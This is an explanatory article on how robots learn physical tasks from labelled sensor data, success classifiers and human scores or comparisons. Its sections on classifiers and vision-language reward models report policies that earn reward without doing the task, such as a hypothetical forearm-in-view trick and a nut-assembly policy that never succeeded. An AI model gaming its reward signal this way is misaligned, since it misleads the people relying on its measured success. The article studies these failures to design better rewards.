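# Teaching robots physical tasks with labelled sensor data and human feedback

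## What a robot is given in place of a goal

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which machines learn physical skills from data instead of following movements an engineer programmed. These skills include grasping, stacking, inserting a plug and walking. Designers teach these skills mostly with two kinds of signal. They label recorded sensor data, for example by marking one clip as a success and another as a failure, or they collect human feedback by asking people to score, compare or correct what the robot does. Many systems use both, since a model trained on labels can then produce scores without a person present.

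The designers' intended goal is a change in the physical world, but with either signal the learning algorithm receives only numbers. People or programs produce those numbers using only recordings of the world.

### A robot and three drawers

Suppose designers want a robot arm with a camera to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments on robots that learn from camera-based scores, uses a task like this in a physics simulator and defines success as the middle drawer being open by at least 54 millimetres.

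That figure describes the *state*, the full physical situation at a given moment, which includes how far out each drawer is, where the arm is, and whether the gripper is holding the handle. An *observation* is what the sensors record of the state. *VPWEM* (2026), a paper on memory in robots, uses the usual formal distinction, in which the task has a state but the robot receives only observations, such as colour images and readings of its own joints. From the front, a drawer open by 54 millimetres may differ from a closed one by little more than a strip of shadow, and the arm may block the view altogether. Luo and colleagues can check the distance because a simulator stores every object's position, but the models that score the robot in their experiments receive only images and the written instruction.

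A *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. For the drawer, it takes in the latest camera image and returns the next few movements of the arm. In the Luo experiments it is a neural network with about 250 million adjustable numbers, and learning changes those numbers. Ideally a policy would use every observation since the start, because one image can leave out something that matters, such as whether the gripper has already pulled at the handle and slipped, but most existing methods keep only a short window of recent observations.

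An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as a loop of observing and acting that runs for some number of steps, after which the environment typically resets. With a physical robot, somebody has to do this reset by hand, for example by pushing a drawer shut, while a simulator does it automatically.

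### Imitation and reward

*Supervised learning* fits a model to examples that come with the right answer. For the drawer, a person might steer the arm by remote control through fifty successful openings. The recordings then contain thousands of images, each paired with the movement the person made at that point. In imitation learning, training adjusts the policy until its movement for each image is close to the person's. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents a software library for robot learning, says this approach is appealing in practice because nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less exploring that could be risky.

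Imitation, though, measures how closely the robot's movement matches a demonstrated one. If the gripper passes a centimetre to the left of where the person put it, the training error is small, even if the gripper misses the handle and the drawer stays shut.

*Reinforcement learning* works without right answers. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as learning by trial and error from rewards or penalties. The robot acts, a number comes back, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned higher numbers. That number is the *reward*, and the quantity to maximise is

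$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Suppose the robot receives 1 when the drawer opens, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, opening the drawer at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and opening it at step 100 about 0.37, so training favours opening the drawer sooner. With $\gamma = 1$, the expression equals the share of episodes that end in a reward. This is the same as the share in which the drawer opened only if whatever assigns the reward makes no mistakes.

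*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots commonly learn from a single signal at the end of an episode. That signal does not show which of a hundred movements helped. A robot that cannot yet open the drawer may go through many episodes without earning any reward, which is one reason to begin with imitation. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) describe large robot models that are first trained by imitation on a large collection of observations paired with actions, then by reinforcement learning to make the behaviour more precise or add skills.

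The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes imitation learning, which fits demonstrated actions, from reinforcement learning, which optimises outcomes through rewards. In the standard textbook diagram, the environment supplies the reward, and Gammelli and colleagues write that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. This is nearly true of chess, where the rules determine who has won. But a kitchen doesn't produce a number when a drawer slides open, so someone has to build a system that does. Training then increases the number that system produces, which may not produce the outcome the designers intended.

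### Why designers rarely write the reward by hand

In a simulator, the drawer reward is one line of code that returns 1 if the middle drawer's position is at least 54 millimetres and 0 otherwise. Simulated walking still uses rewards written in code. One well-known system in the *Physical AI* survey adds up hand-written terms for tracking, motion, effort, collisions and contact.

A physical robot with a camera receives pixels, not a variable for the drawer's position, and no short formula over pixel values can identify an open drawer across changes of lighting, camera angle and arm position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg to point out that a real robot's reward has to be a function of its sensors. Designers can build a separate vision system that estimates the drawer's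 position, or they can add instruments. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier projects used accelerometers to determine the state of a door, thermal cameras to follow a liquid, and motion-capture equipment to track objects. Every new task needs its own setup, and an ordinary home has none of these instruments in place.

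Eureka, another system in the *Physical AI* survey, generates reward code from a task description and the simulator's code. This automation only partly helps, because the reward code still needs state variables as input. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge such rewards practical in simulation or instrumented settings, but less suitable for open-ended physical scenes.

Some goals resist a formula even when every state variable is available. The standard example is a backflip. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI laboratories, trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from human judgments alone. A person watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices sufficed, and they took less than an hour. For comparison the researchers also wrote a reward by hand, which took two hours. OpenAI's *Learning from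 human preferences* (2017) prints the code, which amounts to this:

reward = spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × slide)

Spin is the speed of backward rotation, height is the height of the body, drive multiplies each motor command by the speed of its joint and adds up the results, and slide is the speed of backward travel. The robot did learn to flip from this formula, though OpenAI found the result a lot less elegant than the flip learned from human judgments, in which the robot landed upright and then flipped again. The formula rewards rotation, especially high off the ground, but has no term for the landing.

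This is weak evidence for any general ratio of effort between giving feedback and writing a formula. It covers one task and one attempt at a formula, and the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the elegance. The hour counts only the person's time, while the simulated robot went through about 70 hours of experience. The comparison still supports the claim that people can recognise a good backflip more easily than they can specify one. The drawer task can be specified in one line, but the robot lacks the measurement needed to apply it. In both cases, a person who watches the video can supply the missing judgment.

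### One judgment, two uses

Suppose a person watches the robot's attempt and presses a key for "yes, the middle drawer is open". That answer is a *success label* if the system stores it with the video as an example for training a model, and a reward if the learning algorithm uses it as the number to increase. The same answer can be used both ways.

Real systems mix the two uses freely. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), which includes trials on a physical arm, a model can supply the reward that a person would otherwise give with a yes-or-no key press. *PAKT* (2026), a study of robots that learn assembly tasks, uses supervised learning on labelled images to train a *success classifier*, a model that estimates the probability that an observation shows success. During reinforcement learning, the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

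The 96-robot project *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) deliberately leaves open whether to update the policy by supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Operators mark each episode as a success or a failure, and the stated objective is simply more task success. A designer could have the policy imitate only the successful episodes, or could use every mark as a reward.

So it says little about a robot to report that it learned "from labels" or "from rewards". Three other questions separate the systems better.

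A judgment may cover a single action, an image, a whole episode or a pair of episodes. An image of an open drawer can't show that the arm knocked over a glass on the way. Comparing two episodes shows which was better, but not whether either succeeded.

A person can judge a robot's new behaviour, but this takes many hours. One training run in the Luo experiments takes 5,040 episodes, which at ten seconds of video each comes to 14 hours of watching. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues considered direct human reward impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The alternative is a *reward model*, which is any learned model that outputs a reward, such as a success classifier.

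A reward model learned from human judgments may need new ones as the robot's policy changes. The robot's actions affect what it observes next, so a changed policy, whether or not it is better, will lead to scenes that were rare or absent when people gave the earlier judgments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the resulting player of the video game Pong sometimes avoided losing points but never scored, repeating the same rally endlessly.

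Four common setups give different answers:

| Setup | What the judgment covers | Who judges new behaviour | Does the judge change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | Each action, with the demonstrator's own movement as the right answer | Nobody | There is no judge |
| Success classifier | Usually an image | The classifier | In some systems; Singh and colleagues add fresh human labels as the robot practises |
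| Live human scores | An episode, or the behaviour of the moment | A person | It can, since the person sees the new behaviour |
| Frozen reward model | Often a series of images from one episode | The model | No |

The rows overlap. A success classifier that designers don't update during training is also a frozen reward model. The backflip system fits no row exactly, because people judged pairs of clips, a reward model scored the new behaviour, and further comparisons kept updating that model. A single robot's training can also use methods from more than one row. Luo and colleagues begin with a policy from supervised learning that opens the correct drawer, the middle one, in 17.2% of attempts. They then train it against a frozen, general-purpose reward model that learned from large collections of robot video, and after that no person judges whether the drawer is open.

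## Labelled sensor data and success classifiers

A model needs examples that a person or a machine has labelled before it can classify a drawer as open or closed. Collecting these examples is often quick. The difficulty is that the model will also score situations the robot reaches later, which nobody has labelled.

### Where the labels come from

A person can stage examples of success and failure. Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021) did this in a simulator for *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, had to grab and lift a cube. Each of ten sessions produced 200 images of the cube in the robot's hand and 440 of the cube outside it, for a total of 6,400 labelled images. The failures outnumber the successes because a robot encounters them more often. Each label is based on a single image, which can't show whether the robot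 is about to drop the cube.

An operator who labels a whole episode considers how it ended, but gives a failed attempt to open a drawer the same label whether the gripper missed the handle or pulled on it and slipped.

Goal photographs take less work, because the person arranges the finished scene by hand and doesn't need to know how the robot could get there. Singh and colleagues collected 80 success images for each of their physical tasks. *REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023) trained a four-fingered robot hand to rotate an object into target poses, using 400 images for each pose. Such a collection contains no failures and doesn't show which features of the scene matter. If the same lamp lit every photograph, the light is as good a sign of success as the object's position.

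Sensors can supply labels without a person watching. The largest early projects taught robots to grasp, because a robot can test a grasp by itself. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran 6 to 14 robot arms for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts. People only switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins. The system recorded a success if the gripper's fingers stopped more than one centimetre apart, since something was presumably holding them open. That rule missed thin objects, so the robots also performed a drop test. The camera photographed the bin after the grasp and again after the gripper released whatever it held. If the two pictures differed, the robot had picked something up.

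Levine and colleagues used these labels to train a network that predicts whether a gripper movement will lead to a successful grasp. The robot then kept choosing movements with a high predicted chance of success. It failed on 20% of 100 grasps of unfamiliar objects, compared with 69% for random grasps and 35% for a hand-designed system with a depth camera.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) turned a similar drop test into a reward for reinforcement learning. Seven robots made 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot hours. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, with 0.05 subtracted for each step before the end to encourage speed. The final policy grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

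Kalashnikov and colleagues examined 28 grasps that the image test had counted as failures and found that three were successes. They note that the test can overlook small objects. Checking recorded failures cannot reveal failures that the test counted as successes. The result also depends on when the test is run. In several attempts the robot lifted a toy octopus by a tentacle and ended the episode, but the toy slipped out as the arm rose further, so the system recorded a failure.

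The drop test shows only that the contents of the bin changed when the gripper opened. It does not show which object the robot picked up or whether the grip damaged it. Neither matters much if the task is to pick up any object, but a robot that must open the middle drawer needs a label that depends on whether it opened the right drawer. Few household tasks have a check as simple as the drop test.

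Mistaken automatic labels also affect imitation. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how a failed attempt that passes the robot's own success check enters the training set as a good example for the policy to copy. The study tried to find such failures afterwards in simulated data, using only recordings that had passed the check. With the robot's readings of its own body, distinguishing these failures from real successes depended on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a noiseless simulator can resolve but a real robot's sensors could not.

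A demonstration is also labelled data, in which each image is labelled with a movement. The label is useful only if the robot can make that movement. An operator who guides an arm by hand may push it faster or more abruptly than its controller allows, so *PAKT* applies the robot's limits during guidance and stores the resulting movement.

### From labels to a reward

A success classifier is usually a neural network, whose estimate for an image is a number $p$ between 0 and 1. At first these numbers are arbitrary. Training adjusts the network to reduce the *cross-entropy*, which measures how badly its estimates fit the labels:

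$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big]$$

Here the sum covers only the $N$ labelled images, $y_n$ is 1 if image $n$ shows success and 0 if it shows failure, and the logarithm is natural. An image of an open drawer adds 0.105 to the sum if the network gives it 0.90 and 4.6 if the network gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most.

The designers can then let the robot practise and reward it at each step with

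$$r_t=\log p(\text{success}\mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at that step. The reward is 0 if the classifier is certain of success and negative otherwise. For an image of a real success, it is the cross-entropy with the sign reversed. While the classifier is learning, the images stay fixed and the network changes until open drawers score highly. While the policy is learning, the network stays fixed and the robot changes what the camera sees until the score rises. Opening the drawer is one way to do that.

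The logarithm increases the reward for early progress. If the classifier's estimate rises from 0.001 to 0.01 as the gripper nears the handle, the reward rises by 2.3, while the probability rises by only 0.009. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often increase smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which helps a policy that has never succeeded.

Using $\log p$ as the reward also changes the effect of time. Mouliets and colleagues used the classifier's output directly as the reward, so every step added a positive amount. They noticed that a robot that finished sooner received less reward in total. With one learning algorithm, the policy with the highest average reward, 2.5, succeeded in 80% of attempts, while another with an average of 1.83 succeeded in 97%. With $\log p$, each extra step lowers the total reward unless the classifier's output is 1. This favours quick success,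 but also any failure that ends the episode early.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, interpret the formula probabilistically, treating success as an event that may happen at each step. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so maximising the sum of $\log p$ favours policies that make the event likely to happen at *every* step. This suits a task such as keeping a pole balanced, but for the drawer, one success is enough. If $p$ is 0.5 at each of ten independent steps, the probability of success at every step is about 0.001, while the probability of at least one success is about 0.999.

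Fu and colleagues derive a separate learning rule for the at-least-once version. They compared the two rules on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, with event probabilities written by hand. The block's closest distance to the target averaged 0.25 under the at-least-once rule and 0.36 under the every-step rule. Each rule had five trials, with a spread of about 0.2, so this is only weak evidence that the rules differ. When a classifier supplies the probabilities, a single image with a wrongly high score is enough to make the whole episode look successful under the at-least-once rule.

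### Unfamiliar images and rare successes

Suppose the classifier gives an open drawer a success probability of 0.90, so the reward is $\log 0.90=-0.105$. During practice the robot holds its forearm close to the camera, producing a view that appears nowhere in the labelled set. The classifier gives this view 0.97, so its reward is $\log 0.97=-0.030$, which is higher than the reward for the open drawer. If the robot could hold either scene for 100 steps, the total reward would be −10.5 for the open drawer and −3.0 for the forearm view.

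The classifier may make no errors on its labelled images and still give wrong outputs for images unlike them, because cross-entropy doesn't constrain its output there. In ordinary image classification, a few such errors are often tolerable because they don't affect which images the classifier receives next. But when a policy earns reward from an image that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, the policy learns to produce more images like that one.

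A threshold changes this example only a little. PAKT's rule gives a reward of 1 for any output above 0.85, so the open drawer and the forearm receive the same reward, and training favours whichever the robot can reach sooner or more reliably.

Even on familiar images, false positives can make up a large share of rewarded episodes when success is rare. If 5% of 1,000 episodes succeed, a classifier that passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures will reward about 47.5 of the 50 successes and 47.5 of the 950 failures. Half of the rewarded episodes are then failures, although the classifier judges 95% of all episodes correctly.

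In general, if $b$ is the share of episodes that succeed, $s$ the share of successes that pass and $f$ the share of failures that pass, the proportion of rewards that are deserved is

$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

With the same classifier, 84% of rewarded episodes are failures when 1% of attempts succeed, but only 5% are failures when half succeed. Luo and colleagues' drawer policy started at a 17.2% success rate, at which about 20% of rewarded episodes would be failures. Rewards are therefore least reliable early in training, when the policy has the most to learn from them. Demonstrations help, even with the classifier unchanged, by raising the share of real successes in the data.

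This calculation applies to a classifier that judges each episode once. Many systems check every image and end the episode as soon as one is classified as a success, so they need a much lower false-positive rate. If a failed episode has 100 images and each has an independent 1% chance of being classified as a success, the chance of at least one such error is 63%. Neighbouring images look alike, so their errors are not independent and the real figure would usually be lower. Still, accuracy measured on separate images is a poor predictor of how many failed episodes will earn a reward.

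### Remedies from 2018 to 2023

Fu and colleagues proposed taking the missing failures from the robot's own experience. Their method, VICE, starts with only examples of success. After the policy runs for a while, the classifier learns to separate these examples from the states the policy just visited. The policy then trains using the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats. If the robot discovers the forearm trick, the classifier trains on images of the forearm as failures in the next round and gives them a lower score.

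They compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained to distinguish success states from states reached by a randomly moving robot. They ran five trials of each simulated task. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away. Under the every-step rule, it finished an average of 2.71 from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 with VICE. In another, where an arm pushes a cylinder to a target, the final distances were 0.25 and 0.09. VICE also did better on both tasks than a reward that was always correct but given only inside the goal region. The average distances with that reward were 1.61 for crawling and 0.17 for pushing. This is probably because VICE's reward rises gradually, which gives the robot some guidance before its first success.

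The weak point of VICE is that it counts everything the policy does as failure, including real successes. An ordinary classifier trained this way would become less and less sure about open drawers as the robot got better at opening them. Once the policy's images were indistinguishable from the success examples, and equally numerous, the best possible output would be 0.5 for both. VICE partly corrects for this by building the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier:

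$$D(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

$D$ is the classifier's estimate that state $s$ and action $a$ came from the success examples, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses that action. The method learns $p$, which in theory remains a usable reward even when $D$ can no longer distinguish the success examples from the policy's own actions. In practice, the method needed many examples to keep its measure of success reliable. Fu and colleagues used 500 for the crawling robot and 10,000 for the pushing arm. Singh and colleagues add that the original method needed millions of steps of practice, which is too many for most physical robots.

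Singh and colleagues reduced both numbers by letting the classifier learn from stored experience as well as the latest attempts, and by asking a person for labels during training. At regular intervals, the system picks the image with the highest success score since the last question and asks the person whether it really shows success. They also tried the more common strategy of asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain, but it worked poorly. The policy is trained to reach states whose images score highly, so any false positives that matter will be among images with scores like 0.97 rather than uncertain ones with scores like 0.5.

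Tests of the approach on a physical arm used 80 success images per task. The table shows each trained policy's success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Questions to the person | Robot time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | About 90 minutes | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | About 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
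| Put a book into a shelf | 75 | About 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person judged fewer than one in 200 of the steps the robot took. Without VICE, the classifier badly needs examples of failure, and each "no" supplies one. VICE already counts every image as a failure, so a "no" adds nothing, but a "yes" supplies a new example of success. VICE is short of these examples when it starts with 80 photographs instead of 10,000.

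A policy with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all ten trials about 11% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't show that the true rate is close to 100%. The fixed classifier's scores of zero are more informative because they occurred on all three tasks. In simulation, with five training runs per method, the fixed classifier also failed on most runs at opening a cabinet door and at picking up a tennis ball.

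The book task also shows an advantage of a success classifier over a single goal photograph. The shelf had more than one empty slot, and the success images covered different slots. The robot learned to use whichever slot was nearest to its starting position, whereas a reward for matching one photograph would have sent it to the same slot each time.

Asking a person whether the robot succeeded also has limits. The person judges the same kind of image that the classifier receives, so they may answer "yes" when a failure is hidden from the camera. Their answers correct the classifier only on what the robot has already tried. If the questions stop while the policy is still changing, the robot can start producing images that nobody has checked.

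Hu and colleagues addressed a different problem, the instability of a classifier that keeps changing. They used VICE for the robot hand in REBOOT and added two kinds of *regularisation*, constraints that keep a network from fitting its examples too closely. One is mixup, which Singh and colleagues had also used. It blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so a mixture of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. The other is a gradient penalty, which discourages large changes in the output when the pixels change slightly. Hu and colleagues found strong regularisation essential for stable training from images, and it also made the reward rise more gradually.

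A smooth score can still be wrong. If the forearm view is far from every labelled image, the score can rise gradually to 0.97 as the images approach that view. REBOOT also revealed a practical problem with changing the classifier. The hand reused experience from earlier objects to learn new ones about twice as fast, but the classifier for a new object would have given almost all the old experience a negligible reward. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the rewards that each earlier object's own classifier had computed, so one training run combined rewards based on several definitions of success.

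### Practice since 2024

The most widely copied recipe is simpler than these methods. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released *SERL*, software for training physical robots with a fixed classifier, VICE or a hand-written reward. They used the robot's own position to judge whether it had inserted a component into a circuit board, which was enough because the gripper held the part rigidly. For the other two main tasks, routing a cable through a clip and moving an object between bins, they used fixed classifiers rather than VICE. Each policy succeeded in all 100 trials. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 for the cable and 105 for the object, including the time to learn a policy that put the object back.

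Its successor, HIL-SERL, made the classifier a standard first step for a wider range of tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose camera views that show the result, and crop the images to the area of interest.
2. Steer the robot by remote control to collect about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images. This takes around five minutes.
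3. Train a classifier for that one task, and collect more examples if it makes false positives or false negatives. It generally exceeds 95% accuracy on test images.
4. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations, then start reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. A person watches and takes over the controls when the robot gets stuck.

The reported success rate reached 100% on every task, including inserting memory into a computer motherboard, assembling a shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. Policies trained by imitation on a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7% success. The computer started after the robot had assembled the motherboard parts, which provided a check that did not depend on the classifier.

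These results are hard to reconcile with the scores of zero that Singh and colleagues got from a fixed classifier, unless the rest of the training setup matters a great deal. Several differences probably contribute. The HIL-SERL classifier learned from real failures that a person had produced with the robot, and cropping the images made unfamiliar views less likely. Demonstrations and corrections kept the policy near behaviour that works and made real successes common from the start. The operator could also see when the robot was earning rewards without completing the task. None of the headline results separates these factors, so they don't show that a fixed classifier would be safe without the operator. Cropping also prevents the classifier from responding to events outside the frame, such as the arm knocking over a glass.

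HIL-SERL was still the baseline for new work in 2026. PAKT keeps HIL-SERL's learning method and yes-or-no classifier reward, but changes how the operator guides the arm and how the controller follows. On four assembly tasks, these changes cut the time per attempt by 23% to 48% and the number of human interventions by 62% to 86%. One trained operator gave all the guidance.

In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that designers still usually train the classifier before practice begins and then leave it fixed. Even a change in lighting can then make its scores wrong. Their system updates the classifier using the confirmation that operators already give when the robot succeeds. It labels confirmed images as successes and all others as provisional failures. It never uses the classifier's own predictions as success labels, because the classifier could then learn to repeat a confident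 mistake. To keep isolated errors from producing a reward, the system also requires the score to stay above a high threshold for several images in a row.

EvoHIL inherits a version of VICE's problem, since an operator who is slow or distracted leaves real successes among the failures. Zhang and colleagues express this as

$$P(\text{confirmed}\mid o)=q(o)\,P(\text{success}\mid o)$$

where $q(o)$ is the chance that the operator confirms a success when observation $o$ shows one. If $q$ is the same everywhere, the classifier's scores are too low but still rank images correctly. Suppose instead that the operator confirms 80% of successes in bright light and 20% in dim light. A certain success in dim light then scores 0.20, below the 0.40 of a bright image that has only an even chance of being a success. Zhang and colleagues accordingly evaluate the updated classifier by its agreement with the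 operator's confirmations, and don't present that as its accuracy on true success.

Other recent systems avoid training a new classifier for each task by showing images to a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large amounts of pictures and text, and asking whether the robot has finished. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, early projects first trained such models further on examples of completed tasks, while its own method uses a model without further training. These systems need fewer labels, but they still produce false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy for assembling a nut earned increasing reward from an unadapted model but never completed the task. *Robometer* (2026) reports that one reward model often gave the maximum score when the robot handled the wrong object.

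*VLAW* (2026) found that even a model with further training too often reported success when it gave a plain "yes" or "no" about a 16-frame video. The system now reads the probability that the model assigns to "yes" and counts the episode as a success only above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. A stricter rule can be worth some missed successes, as the base-rate example shows. If the rule passes only 80% of successes but cuts the share of failures that pass from 5% to 1%, then 1,000 episodes with 50 successes give 40 deserved rewards and 9.5 undeserved ones, so the undeserved share falls from a half to about a fifth. The 0.8 threshold would still pass the forearm view, which scored 0.97.

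## Human scores, comparisons and corrections

A success classifier learns from images to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones. A person watching the robot can also see that the gripper is heading for the wrong handle, or that this pull was better than the last one. Designers collect such judgments as live scores, choices between two clips, curves drawn over a video, or corrections in which the person takes the controls. These methods take different amounts of the person's time and make different assumptions about what the person meant.

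### Live scores

The most direct method lets a person praise or scold the robot while it acts. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave trainers two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Their method, TAMER, uses the key presses to train a model that predicts how the trainer would score each possible action in the current state. The system takes the action with the highest predicted score and can keep acting after the trainer leaves. It doesn't learn from periods without key presses, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

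TAMER treats the trainer's score as a label for the action and learns to predict it through ordinary supervised learning, rather than adding up future scores as reinforcement learning would. Knox and Stone argue that this works because an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences. For example, the trainer approves when the gripper turns towards the middle handle because turning that way should lead to an open drawer.

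The system still has to work out which action the trainer was judging, since people take time to react. In one test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, choosing a new action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press was a response to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

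Nineteen people trained the car and nine trained a Tetris player. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the programs they trained cleared 66 lines on average. One automatic method needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines, but programs that practised for thousands of games cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. So human scores produced a passable player quickly, but not a very strong one. Neither test involved a physical robot.

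TAMER's model works best if the trainer always gives an action in a particular state the same score. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would instead raise their standards as the system improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether scores depend on the learner's usual behaviour. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing a green area. For the first two rounds, some workers saw the dog walk through the green area, others saw it avoid the area by a needlessly long detour, and the rest saw it take the ideal path. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

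The workers scored each step from −50 to 50, and their scores for the same step depended on what the dog had done before. The first step of the final detour averaged 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green area, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the ideal path.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret a score as an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the robot's usual behaviour:

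$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total expected if it follows the policy from state $s$. The advantage of an action is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. If missing the drawer handle is worth 0.1, touching it 0.4 and gripping it 0.9, then touching the handle has an advantage of about 0.3 for a robot that nearly always misses, but about −0.5 once the robot nearly always grips it.

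The COACH method changes the policy directly. A positive score makes the robot's recent actions more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely. The trainer can praise a good action less and less as the robot adopts it, without causing the robot to unlearn it.

TAMER can unlearn a behaviour this way, as the researchers showed with TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for staying still, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its predicted score for staying still below its score for driving forward.

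With COACH, a TurtleBot robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and the team had built the robot's image features by hand for the two coloured objects. It is therefore hard to infer how well COACH would work for an untrained person in a kitchen.

The dog experiment also only partly fits the advantage account. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, it is doing as well as usual, so the advantage is zero, but people gave that step −18.3. They seem to have judged it partly against the shortest path, which the researchers had asked them to teach. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) also found that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds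 of feedback, including scores that follow the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

The main drawback of live scores is that they demand the trainer's attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft, but a trainer still has to watch. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, write that expecting continuous feedback from someone who also has work to do is impractical and can frustrate them. Their robot helps a person assemble a pizza and learns from both the person's choices and button presses. In simulation, combining the two gave better estimates of the person's preferences, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

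### Comparisons between clips

Christiano and colleagues reduced the watching by asking people about only a small sample of the robot's behaviour. The system that learned the backflip runs three processes at once:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
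3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model outputs a number for every step, although nobody ever supplies such a number. Christiano and colleagues connect these numbers to the choices with a formula that resembles the rating system for chess players:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{\exp(R_A)}{\exp(R_A)+\exp(R_B)}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums of the predicted rewards over clips A and B. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 0.73 probability that the person will choose A. Training reduces the cross-entropy, as it does for a success classifier. This pair adds 0.31 to the cross-entropy if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. If they choose B, training pushes the two sums towards the opposite order.

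Reward sums of 102 and 101 also give a probability of 0.73, because only the difference matters. A robot that has never opened the drawer can still produce thousands of useful pairs of attempts, and the reward model will learn from them which failures are better than others. However, no particular reward value will mean that the drawer is open.

The formula must also allow for mistakes. If the sums differ by 10, the formula gives people almost no chance of choosing the clip with the lower sum, so one careless click would add about 10 to the error. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The lower clip then always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, and a careless click adds no more than about 3.

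The system trains several reward models and shows people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. On some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

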